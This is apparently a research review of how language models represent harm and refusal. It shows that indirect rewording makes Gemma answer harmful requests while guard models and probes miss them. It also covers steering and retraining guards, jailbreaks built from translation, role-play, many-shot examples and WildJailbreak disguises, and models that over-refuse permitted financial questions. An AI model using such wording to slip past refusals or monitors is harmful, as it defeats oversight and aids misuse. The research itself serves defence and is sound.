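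### One request at three levels of explicitness

A reading that follows harm should stay the same when a harmful request is reworded without changing its purpose. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this on 647 harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Aegis 2.0. Each request had an indirect version that implied its aim, a direct version that stated it plainly, and a blunt version that stated it with nothing softened.

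Karne kept each original request as one of its three versions and had a language model write the other two. Two judge models checked that all three asked for the same thing and differed clearly in explicitness. Two people then each checked a sample of 100 requests, and judged the purpose to be the same in 97 and 100 per cent of cases. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit 88 and 83 per cent of the time, but often mixed up the direct and blunt versions. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than that between direct and blunt.

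Karne sent every version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne measured harm readings using Zhao and colleagues' method and expressed them in standard deviations of the readings for 10,000 ordinary prompts. A reading above 2.1 is higher than 99 per cent of the readings for those prompts. The last column combines Karne's two groups, weighted by size.

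| Wording | Requests answered | Average harm reading when refused | Average harm reading when answered | Average harm reading overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Direct | 71 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Blunt | 12 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

The model answered 28 times as many indirect requests as blunt ones, and its harm reading fell as the wording became softer. It refused 284 requests in both the blunt and direct versions but answered them in the indirect version. For these requests, the harm reading fell by 2.4 standard deviations from the direct version to the indirect one, and the refusal reading fell by 5.0. This subset probably exaggerates the effect of wording on the harm reading, because the model is more likely to answer a request whose reading drops sharply. Across all 647 requests, the harm reading fell by about 1.5 standard deviations between the same two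 versions.

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the plain harmful requests that models accepted had harm readings close to those of refused requests. Many of the indirect requests seem to have succeeded because the model detected less harm, rather than because it detected the harm and complied anyway.

But the harm reading has the same weakness as the probes. Karne derived the direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in WildGuardMix and did not match the two sets for explicitness. In the small example above, softening a harmful request lowers its score from 5 to 1 even though the number for harm stays at 1. Gemma's reading could have fallen for the same reason while its activations still held other information about harm. Karne's results show that this widely used reading depends on wording, but they don't show that everything the model encodes about harm depends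 on it.

### Is an indirect request a milder one?

Karne tested whether indirect requests get lower harm readings because they ask for something less harmful. If they do, the lower readings and the decision to answer are both correct. The test used the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered in a softer version. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, not the softened version the model had seen. For 297 of the 344 (86 per cent), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

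Human checks suggest the true figure may be higher. Two people read about 200 answers and judged whether each gave the user what the original request asked for in a usable form. One said yes to all 198 they rated, and the other to 194 of 200. Most of the answers would therefore have helped someone who wanted to do harm about as much as answers to the blunt request.

A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the model has only the text to go on, and an indirect request is weaker evidence that the user means harm. A blunt request may state a malicious purpose outright, while an indirect one may be framed as hypothetical or give an innocent reason. Questions about the past, for example, often come from people interested in history. If people who write indirectly are usually harmless, a lower estimate of harm is reasonable. The harm grades can't show whether the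 lower estimate is justified, because they measure what an answer could be used for, not how likely the user is to misuse it.

However, having good reason to suspect the user less doesn't always justify answering. If an answer would be dangerous no matter who received it, the politeness of the question shouldn't matter much. The objection is stronger for requests where the danger depends almost entirely on who is asking.

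Language models wrote 633 of the 647 indirect versions, so the results also concern a particular style of indirect writing. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests and 27 of the blunt ones, so the compliance result isn't specific to Gemma. But Karne measured harm readings only in Gemma and two guard models.

### Guards and probes miss the same requests

Developers often put a guard model or a probe in front of an assistant to catch harmful requests that the assistant would otherwise answer. Karne tested four guard models, two probes on Gemma's activations and a version of Latent Guard, the detector Zhao and colleagues built on the harm reading. Karne set each monitor to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which counts how many of the 344 requests from the previous test each monitor missed.

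| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged when Gemma refused | Indirect requests flagged when Gemma answered | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94 | 26 | 4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 | 55 | 26 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99 | 63 | 47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76 | 63 | 55 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94 | 67 | 21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99 | 71 | 22 | 259 |
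| Latent Guard | 87 | 66 | 24 | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the ones that need a monitor. Llama Guard 3 caught 94 per cent of the blunt requests, nearly all of which Gemma would have refused anyway, but only 4 per cent of the indirect ones that Gemma answered.

The answered requests might also be less severe than the refused ones, which would be a good reason to flag them less often. Karne therefore divided the requests into eight kinds of harm. Taken together, the four guard models flagged a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones in every category. Differences between categories, such as the model answering questions about fraud but refusing questions about weapons, don't fully explain the pattern, though severity can still vary within a category.

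Combining monitors didn't help much. Karne tried every pair, flagging a request if either monitor did, while allowing only 1 per cent of ordinary prompts to be flagged. No pair missed fewer of the 344 requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which missed 153. When Karne averaged the two monitors' scores instead, only one of the 21 pairs did better, missing 133.

The probes and Latent Guard use Gemma's activations, so their failures should show some overlap with Gemma's own. The guard models take only the text as input, so they must have developed a similar weakness separately. This is probably because their training data, like the assistant's, contained far more blunt harmful requests than indirect ones, but Karne didn't test this.

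### Changing a guard's verdict without changing the text

So far, the evidence shows only that softer wording and lower harm readings go together. To test whether explicitness itself affects a guard's verdict, Karne steered Qwen3Guard. For half of the requests, Karne averaged the change in the guard's activations between the indirect version and the blunt one. This gave an explicitness direction e, of length 1, and a typical size s for the change. Karne then took the indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered and added the change to the guard's activations:

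h′ = h + α s e

When α is 1, this moves the activations by as much as an average rewrite from indirect to blunt wording, without changing the text. The table shows the percentage of requests the guard flagged.

| Strength α | Explicitness direction | Same direction without its harm component | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
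| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

The explicitness direction calculated from harmless requests is the most informative. The ordinary one could have included evidence of bad intent, since a blunt harmful request may state a malicious purpose. To rule this out, Karne rewrote 450 harmless requests at the same three levels of explicitness and recalculated the direction. Moving the guard's activations along this new direction still made it flag nearly every request and raised its harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations. In this guard, blunt phrasing alone raises the reading that is supposed to track harm.

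Explicitness also affected the guard's verdict without changing its harm reading. Karne removed the part of the explicitness direction that lay along the guard's harm direction, then steered with the remainder at full strength. The harm reading stayed almost unchanged, but the guard flagged 85 per cent of the requests. Either explicitness affects the verdict independently of harm, or the guard also encodes harm along directions that Karne didn't remove.

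Karne applied the steering only to harmful requests, so the test doesn't show that explicitness alone is enough to make the guard flag a request. The requests may already have scored moderately high because of what they asked for, and more explicit activations may then have raised those scores above the cut-off. That would fit the guard's usual behaviour, since it flagged only 0.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts despite their alarming words.

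### Training a guard on every wording

If guards rely on explicitness because the harmful examples in their training data are usually blunt, training them on harmful requests at every level of explicitness should weaken that reliance. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. After each kind of training, Karne reset the cut-off so that the guard flagged 1 per cent of ordinary prompts.

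The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs. The column for indirect harmful requests covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in their indirect form. The last column averages over 24 other collections of harmful prompts, including disguised requests and translations.

| Training | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Other harmful prompts caught |
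|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |

The second and third rows use the same harmful requests and the same number of training examples. Changing only the wording raised the share of indirect requests caught from 42 to 98 per cent. But the guard trained on harmful requests at three levels also flagged 16.1 per cent of harmless requests phrased indirectly. Every indirect request in its training data had been harmful, so it had partly learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm.

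Adding harmless requests at the same three levels of explicitness to the training data removed most of these false alarms, and the guard still caught 89 per cent of the indirect harmful requests. Explicitness no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests in training, much as training on a lookalike removed the weight on form in the earlier worked example.

The test requests and the training requests came from the same rewriting process, so the guard might have learned that process's style of indirect harmful writing. The other 24 collections are a better check. On harmful requests that use persuasive arguments, the untrained guard caught 8 per cent and the guard trained on both kinds of request at three levels caught 36 per cent. The training carried over to new styles, but much less than one would expect from the 89 per cent.

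It also did not solve the problem of alarming words, since the guard still flagged 9.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts. Karne reduced this to 4.8 per cent by adding harmless requests containing such words, again at three levels, and penalising changes to the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. The guard then caught 88 per cent of the indirect harmful requests, but only 23 per cent of the persuasive ones.

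### When harmless lookalikes make a guard worse

A more common remedy for false alarms is to add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne tried this with 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, and it made the results worse. The table again gives percentages.

| Training | Indirect harmful requests caught | Persuasive harmful requests caught | Other harmful prompts caught |
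|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 42 | 12 | 46 |
| Original wording and OR-Bench | 4 | 0 | 33 |
| Three levels, harmful and harmless | 89 | 36 | 55 |
| Three levels, harmful and harmless, and OR-Bench | 91 | 4 | 44 |

OR-Bench's harmless prompts tend to approach dangerous topics indirectly, as many disguised attacks do. Karne concludes that the guard learned to treat this style as safe. In the worked example's terms, the indirect form gained a negative weight large enough to cancel the effect of harm.

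The last row shows that protection against this can be narrow. The guard's training included harmful requests in the rewriting model's indirect style, and it kept catching them. It included no harmful requests in a persuasive style, and on those the guard lost everything it had gained from training at three levels. A developer who tested only the indirect style would have missed this loss.

Xue and colleagues built matched examples from refusal triggers, and these did far less harm, probably because each had a harmful counterpart in the training data, so the content the two shared appeared with both labels. Harmless lookalikes seem to be risky when no harmful training examples share their style.

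Training also made the guard's internal harm reading much less sensitive to wording. Before training, 13 per cent of the indirect requests that Gemma answered had a reading above the threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. After training on harmful and harmless requests at three levels, 95 per cent did. The gap in average reading between requests that Gemma refused and those it answered shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. These figures overstate the improvement, because the guard had trained on 450 of the 647 requests measured.

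## Is harm one idea or many inside a model, and where does it come from?

A model that recognises fraud, hate speech and bomb-making as harmful may use one general feature for all of them or a separate feature for each. If they share a feature, correcting how the model classifies fraud could also improve how it classifies other harms. Otherwise, each kind of harm would need its own corrections, and a kind nobody had thought of might have no feature at all.

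### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten everyday prompts from Alpaca, and its weights gave a direction for that kind of harm.

They then measured how nearly the 55 directions lay along one line. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the line that captures as much as possible of the directions' total squared length (σ₁²), then a perpendicular line that captures as much as possible of the rest (σ₂²), and so on. The first line's share is

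σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²)

This share was at least 95 per cent in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 directions were almost parallel. That looks like strong evidence for a single idea of harm.

But Shah and colleagues compared every kind of harm with the same harmless Alpaca prompts, which can make unrelated directions look similar, as in the earlier example with WildGuardMix. The probes classified 90 per cent of new prompts from the same collections correctly, but only 65 per cent of prompts from other collections. Some of the words they scored highly had little to do with harm, such as "Halifax" and "spokesman" for the weapons probe.

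The 55 directions also did not contain everything that separated the two sets of prompts. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, the new probes they trained were still highly accurate. Ablating all 55 directions while the model answered harmful requests barely changed its behaviour, with safe responses rising from 89 to 91 per cent.

### What remains after subtracting general harm

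Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, matched each harmful request with its own harmless counterpart instead of using a shared harmless set. In one pair, both requests are for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. The researchers collected 100 such pairs for each of 11 categories of harm, keeping only those in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. They also made a mixed set of 100 pairs drawn from all the categories.

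For each set, they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. The mixed set gave a general harm direction, and each category gave a direction of its own. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

ṽ = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

Here v is the category's direction, ĝ is the general harm direction scaled to length 1, and ṽ is the remainder. This is the earlier ablation formula applied to a direction instead of an activation. For example, if ĝ is (1, 0), a category with v = (4, 3) leaves a remainder of (0, 3), and one with v = (4, 1) leaves (0, 1).

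A remainder could represent the category's topic, such as computers or money, or something harmful about the category that the general direction doesn't capture. Park and colleagues used the reply inversion test to find out which. They asked three models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether harmless instructions could cause harm, and added a remainder to the models' activations. If the remainder represented only the topic, the models should have kept answering "No".

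| Effect of the remainder on harmless instructions | Categories |
|---|---|
| Made many more look harmful | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Made somewhat more look harmful | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Little or no effect | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

The order of the categories was much the same in all three models. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 between Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. Such close agreement is unlikely to be chance, though some of it may come from using the same list of categories for every model.

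Requests in the two categories at the top, hate speech and pornography, mostly ask the model to write something offensive itself, while many of the other categories involve help with a crime or a deception. The general direction may therefore represent helping with wrongdoing more than offensiveness, which would leave offensiveness in the remainders. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

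They also scaled every remainder to the same length before adding it, so (0, 3) and (0, 1) in the example above would have become identical. The test therefore shows what each remainder does when all are added at the same strength, but not how much the model relies on each one when it reads a real request.

Park and colleagues also added a remainder at one layer and measured the general harm reading in later layers. A remainder is perpendicular to general harm where it is added, so it doesn't immediately change that reading. In later layers, however, most of the remainders raised the reading more than random perpendicular directions did. The model therefore seems to compute part of its general harm reading from signals about particular kinds of harm. If so, it represents harm as many separate ideas in the earlier layers and as something closer to a single idea in the later ones.

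The remainders' effects on refusal were less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0 per cent of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1 per cent. So even within one model, some kinds of harm seem more strongly connected to refusal than others.

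Information about a prompt's harm category is easy to find inside a model, but it may be mostly information about topic. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell ten kinds of harmful prompt apart. Its average AUC was 0.903 after the model's first layer, where little beyond individual words is available, and improved only moderately in deeper layers. Topic can also be separated from the reason for refusing. When Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, the resulting directions depended mainly on the kind of refusal.

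### The weights that produce harmful answers

Activations show what a model represents while it processes one request. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the weights that models need to write harmful answers. They studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion.

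They first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. For every weight W, they then calculated a score:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the model's error on the harmful answers, which is low when the model assigns those answers high probability. The second factor, the gradient, is how fast L changes as W changes. Setting W to zero changes L by about −I, so a weight with a negative score helps produce the harmful answers. If W is 2 and the gradient is −0.1, the score is −0.2, and setting W to zero raises L by about 0.2.

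Many of these weights also help with ordinary writing, so Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on harmless Alpaca examples and left unchanged those that mattered most for those examples. They set the other high-ranking weights to zero. These made up 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion weights in the Llama model.

Chat models refuse most plain harmful requests, so the researchers tested the altered models with jailbreaks. One jailbreak combined translated requests with a role-playing instruction. Across ten languages, the alteration cut Llama's average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.238 to 0.001. It protected less well against a prompt filled with 256 invented examples of an assistant complying, where Llama's score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239.

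Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms share these weights by choosing weights using one kind of harm and testing the model on another. They excluded examples that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights found with malware examples substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights found for different harms also overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions.

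Three control experiments make it less likely that any small set of weights would have done the same.

| Weights removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked for harmful answers | Harmful answers fell sharply and most other abilities survived |
| Next-ranked for harmful answers | Harmful answers fell less |
| Chosen at random, with similar sizes and locations | Almost no change |
| Important for factual answers | Factual accuracy and harmful answers fell together |

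The last control shows that the method can't cleanly remove some abilities. Factual recall seems to share its weights with much else that the model does, while writing harmful answers depends partly on weights that ordinary tasks don't need.

### Producing harm and recognising it

These experiments are about producing harmful content, so they don't show that models use a single idea of harm to recognise such content. Orgad and colleagues found that producing and recognising harmful content were largely separate abilities. Without the weights for harmful answers, the models could still say whether a request was harmful and explain why.

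The altered 14-billion-parameter Qwen refused to answer 91 per cent of questions that only asked whether a request was harmful, so the researchers supplied the opening words of its answer. It then correctly called 90 per cent of harmful requests harmful, down from 99 per cent before the alteration, and wrongly called 8 per cent of harmless ones harmful, up from none. Llama still recognised every harmful request, but the share of harmless requests it wrongly called harmful rose from 2 to 32 per cent.

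Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove models' ability to recognise harm. They managed this in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen while leaving its other abilities largely intact. In Llama, recognition declined only when factual accuracy and the coherence of its writing declined too. Llama therefore seems to recognise harm using much of its general understanding of language rather than a small, dedicated part of the model. That would make sense if judging a request means working out what would happen if the model answered it.

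The shared weights could also reflect safety training more than harm itself. They were found using only answers that the model would normally have refused to give. The model might use the same weights to write answers involving many kinds of harm because safety training treated them alike, whatever the model understood about their consequences. Emergent misalignment involved a different set of weights, since removing the weights for harmful answers did not prevent it.

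### When harm appears during pretraining

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, argued that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and that safety training then connects these concepts to refusal. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of base models, which have had no safety training, separated harmful from ordinary requests with more than 95 per cent accuracy, about as well as in chat models.

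The conclusion may be right, but this evidence for it is weak. The harmful requests came from public test sets and the ordinary ones came from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the two groups differed in wording as well as harm.

A study of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 versions of the model saved during training. For each version, they calculated directions for seven kinds of harm by comparing prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts, with Alpaca prompts.

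The directions separated the two sets very well even before training, when the weights were still random. A model that has learned nothing can't have a concept of harm, so the directions must have picked up differences in vocabulary. After a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores for some kinds of harm fell to an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8. For violence and privacy, they stayed close to 1, so some other superficial difference must have remained.

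The most informative test used harmless prompts that Wang and colleagues had made from harmful ones by replacing the dangerous content and keeping the sentence pattern. On these prompts, the untrained model scored close to chance, and scores generally rose during pretraining. This is better evidence that pretraining produces something like a representation of harm. Results from the probes that Tsatsos trained on base models also support this conclusion.

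Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished chat model with directions taken from earlier versions. Directions from the start of pretraining produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusals. Those from about step 100,000 onward had modest effects of the expected sign, so the finished model still used something that had formed during pretraining. Directions from after pretraining were much more effective. Adding any of the later directions could make the model refuse almost everything, but subtracting it reduced refusals only slightly from their normal rate of 31 per cent, which suggests that harm is only one of several causes of refusal.

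The seven kinds of harm never merged into a single direction. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general harm direction, while privacy was the furthest away, followed by hate speech. These relationships changed little after the first few thousand training steps. Some of the pattern was already visible in the untrained model, so shared vocabulary probably accounts for part of it.

Changing the pretraining data gives more direct evidence about where such representations come from. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Probes identified toxic text more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text, where it made up a quarter of the data. Accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point on average,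 but probes were especially accurate in more parts of the model.

The models trained on some 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default, but became less toxic than the cleaner models when researchers steered them away from toxicity. This benefit began to reverse at the highest proportions of 4chan text. A model apparently needs enough examples of something to represent it clearly, even if the aim is to avoid it. Toxic language is narrower than harm, though, because many harmful requests are polite.

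### What safety training adds

If a model learns the concept of harm in pretraining and safety training only connects refusal to it, then safety training should change the model's refusals a lot but its representation of harm only a little.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made a similar comparison for truth and refusal. The direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in base models and the chat models made from them, and applying either version to a chat model could change its answers about what is true. The refusal direction, however, differed between base and chat models. The table shows the results of applying refusal directions from three related models to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

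| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after ablating it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| The Instruct model itself | 1 | 100 |
| A model trained only to imitate sample answers | 36 | 98 |
| The base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. It had more effect on the model trained on sample answers, where adding it made the model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. Du and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining changes the refusal direction, which fits the idea that this training builds a new connection.

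Base models already connect harm and refusal to some extent. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 90 and 3 per cent for chat models. Refusal directions taken from chat models also worked in base models, but Du and colleagues found that directions taken from base models generally failed in chat models. This is possibly because a base model refuses less consistently, so a direction calculated from its activations reflects more of the difference in wording between harmful and harmless requests and less of whatever causes refusal.

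Base models can continue a refusal without any safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that base models gave fewer harmful answers when researchers began the reply with a phrase such as "I cannot". The chat models it examined differed from their base models mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training may therefore need to teach little more than when to begin a refusal.

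Two findings from Olmo 3 don't fit such a simple division of labour. The first is that the harmfulness directions themselves changed. Maruyama and Pace found that, for every kind of harm they studied, the largest single shift came between the base model and the version trained on sample answers. All the kinds of harm moved together, so the shift may only reflect a general rearrangement of the model's activations. They also don't know how much training separated the two versions. Still, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm between those versions, so training on sample answers may have made the model's concept of harm a little more unified.

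Orgad and colleagues repeated their weight-removal experiment at successive stages of Olmo 3's training. At each stage, they measured how far they could reduce harmful answers while losing at most 5 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. They got the models to comply by supplying the opening words of a harmful answer. For the chat versions, they added a harder test in which they also disabled refusals.

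| Training stage | Reduction in harmfulness score (%) | Reduction with refusals disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, after main pretraining | 37.1 | – |
| Further pretraining | 46.4 | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4 | – |
| Imitation of sample answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference training | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

After the imitation stage, removing the weights worked mostly by making the model refuse more, so much of the benefit disappeared when the model couldn't refuse. After preference training, removing them also damaged the model's ability to write the harmful answer. Safety training therefore seems to make the ability to produce harmful answers easier to separate from the model's other abilities, in addition to attaching refusals to an already formed concept of harm.

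Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the separation came from preference training itself or simply from more training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed much less separation once its refusals were disabled, so learning to follow instructions is probably not enough. Model size also matters, since harmful answers were inseparable from other abilities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and easiest to separate in those with 14 and 32 billion.

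The boundary between pretraining and safety training is also becoming less clear. The base versions of the larger Qwen models already refused many requests and showed a reduction of over 93 per cent. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included examples of refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added refusals, moral education and labels for harmful text to the pretraining data, and the success rate of attacks fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. In models like these, pretraining supplies the concept of harm and some of its connection to refusal.

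The evidence therefore supports a looser version of the original view. Pretraining gives a model much of what it needs to recognise harm, along with some tendency to refuse. Later training makes refusals far more reliable and also changes the representations and abilities they depend on.

### Why it matters how pretraining organises the concept

If refusals build on what a model learned in pretraining, how far they spread should depend on how pretraining organised that knowledge. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested this in a transformer with only two layers. The model received short strings of symbols and had to copy either the first or the last symbol of each, inferring which from four examples.

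One group of models trained equally on both tasks from the start. Another group began with 90 per cent of its training on one task and gradually moved to an even mixture. The researchers then trained both groups to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The uneven group mostly refused only the intended task. The equal group also refused many examples of the task it was supposed to keep doing, especially early in refusal training.

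Refusals spread when the two tasks shared a part of the model, apparently because refusal training made use of the parts that already performed the tasks. In the equal group, disabling the attention part of the second layer reduced accuracy to 52 per cent on one task and 43 per cent on the other, so both tasks depended on it. In the uneven group, disabling it reduced accuracy to 2 per cent on one task but left it at 99 per cent on the other.

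Shared features can be good or bad for a model's representation of harm, depending on whether fraud shares its features mainly with poisoning or with ordinary questions about money. The order of the pretraining data could affect which of these happens.

Only 22 of the 100 models in the equal group learned both tasks well enough to include in the comparison, while all 100 in the uneven group did. Bruijns and colleagues found a similar benefit in a second experiment, where models followed the rules of an invented language more reliably if they first saw mostly sentences that obeyed those rules. Neither experiment involved harm or a model of realistic size.

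### Harm and policy

There may also be no single concept of harm for a model to learn, because developers ask models to refuse requests for different reasons. Park and colleagues used a list of 11 categories that includes political campaigning, such as lobbying and activism, and tailored financial advice, such as retirement planning and managing debt. Shah and colleagues used the same list, so their 55 kinds of harm include tax planning. Planning for retirement doesn't hurt anyone, but companies' usage policies have also covered these subjects.

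There are sensible reasons for such policies. Bad financial advice can cost someone their savings, and large numbers of automatically written campaign messages could distort an election. But the first harm depends on the model making a mistake, the second depends on how many messages people send, and you can't tell either from a single request.

The experiments by Park and colleagues don't really test refusals that rest only on policy. Their harmful campaigning example asks for an advertisement that impersonates a candidate to mislead voters, and the harmless request paired with it asks for an honest advertisement. Their harmful financial example asks for a plan to put all of someone's savings into one meme stock. Both harmful examples involve evident harm or risk. Ordinary requests for campaigning help or financial advice would rarely have qualified as harmful, because the researchers kept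 only requests that the models refused, and chat models usually answer ordinary questions about money. The weak remainders for these two categories are therefore little evidence of how models represent rules that have no connection to visible harm.

Some evidence suggests that models treat permitted financial advice as close to forbidden content. Orgad and colleagues removed weights from several models, then asked them harmless financial questions. They chose finance because models learn to refuse related requests, such as ones about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3 to 70.1 per cent. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models still answered most questions, but they apologised first in 73.0 and 45.9 per cent of their replies respectively, which they had never done before. The altered models had become more cautious in general, which may explain part of the change. Orgad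 and colleagues think that the weights they removed are closely tied to the subjects that the models have learned to refuse. If so, those weights partly reflect what safety training taught the models to refuse, rather than what is harmful.

Researchers could separate harm from policy by choosing requests for which the two disagree, as in this table.

| | The policy forbids it | The policy allows it |
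|---|---|---|
| Answering would cause harm | How to poison a neighbour | How to turn a lonely parent against their friends |
| Answering would be harmless | Which pension fund suits my age and income | How to bake bread |

The table assumes a policy that bans personal financial advice and doesn't mention isolating relatives. After training a model on this policy, researchers could measure its harm reading at the end of each request and its refusal reading at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the model had learned the policy as a separate rule, the pension question would have a low harm reading but a high refusal reading, and the question about the parent would still have a high harm reading. If safety training had taught the model to treat whatever it refuses as harmful, the pension question would have a high harm reading too.

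The second result is plausible when developers mix the two kinds of request in their training data. If the same apology follows the question about poison and the question about pensions, the model can't learn from the examples that it should refuse them for different reasons. Correcting one rule could then alter its judgement of harm, and a later change of policy on financial advice could weaken refusals unrelated to money.

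## Which training ties refusal to harm itself?

Developers who want refusals to depend on harm can improve the corrective data by varying the harmful requests more, pairing them with harmless counterparts, or replacing the stock apology with reasons for refusing.

A lower rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether the training gave the model a better concept of harm, strengthened the link between that concept and refusal, or only added to the list of requests it refuses.

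Training on a wider range of harmful requests should help with requests that resemble the new examples and do little for others. Training that ties refusal more closely to the model's recognition of harm should also help with unfamiliar forms of request and reduce over-refusal, but only where the model already recognizes correctly whether a request is harmful. Training that improves the model's concept of harm should change its internal representations of harm as well as its answers. HARC targets the link between harm and refusal directly by training those representations. Most safety training changes only the example requests and replies, so we have to infer its internal effect from the pattern of results.

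### More varied requests

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WildJailbreak collection to make safety training more varied. The researchers searched logs of real chatbot conversations for tricks users had tried, such as opening with a content warning or passing off a harmful request as humour, and grouped similar ones, which left about 5,700. Language models then disguised plain harmful requests using two to seven of these tricks, chosen at random.

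The collection has 262,000 prompts with replies, of four kinds: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests in similar disguises. Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on about 300,000 general examples plus different parts of the collection. The full mixture included 50,000 examples of each of the four kinds. The table gives percentages. HarmBench's requests were plain, and the DAN prompts were jailbreaks that people had written and shared.

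| Safety data added | HarmBench requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | DAN prompts answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain harmful | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
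| Plain and disguised harmful | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training on plain harmful requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still answered 58.2 per cent of the disguised ones. Training on disguised harmful requests worked better on disguised requests than on plain ones. The disguised requests were rewritten versions of the plain ones, so both sets covered the same kinds of harm, yet refusal did not reliably carry over from one form to the other. Training on both forms fixed this, which is what wider coverage would produce.

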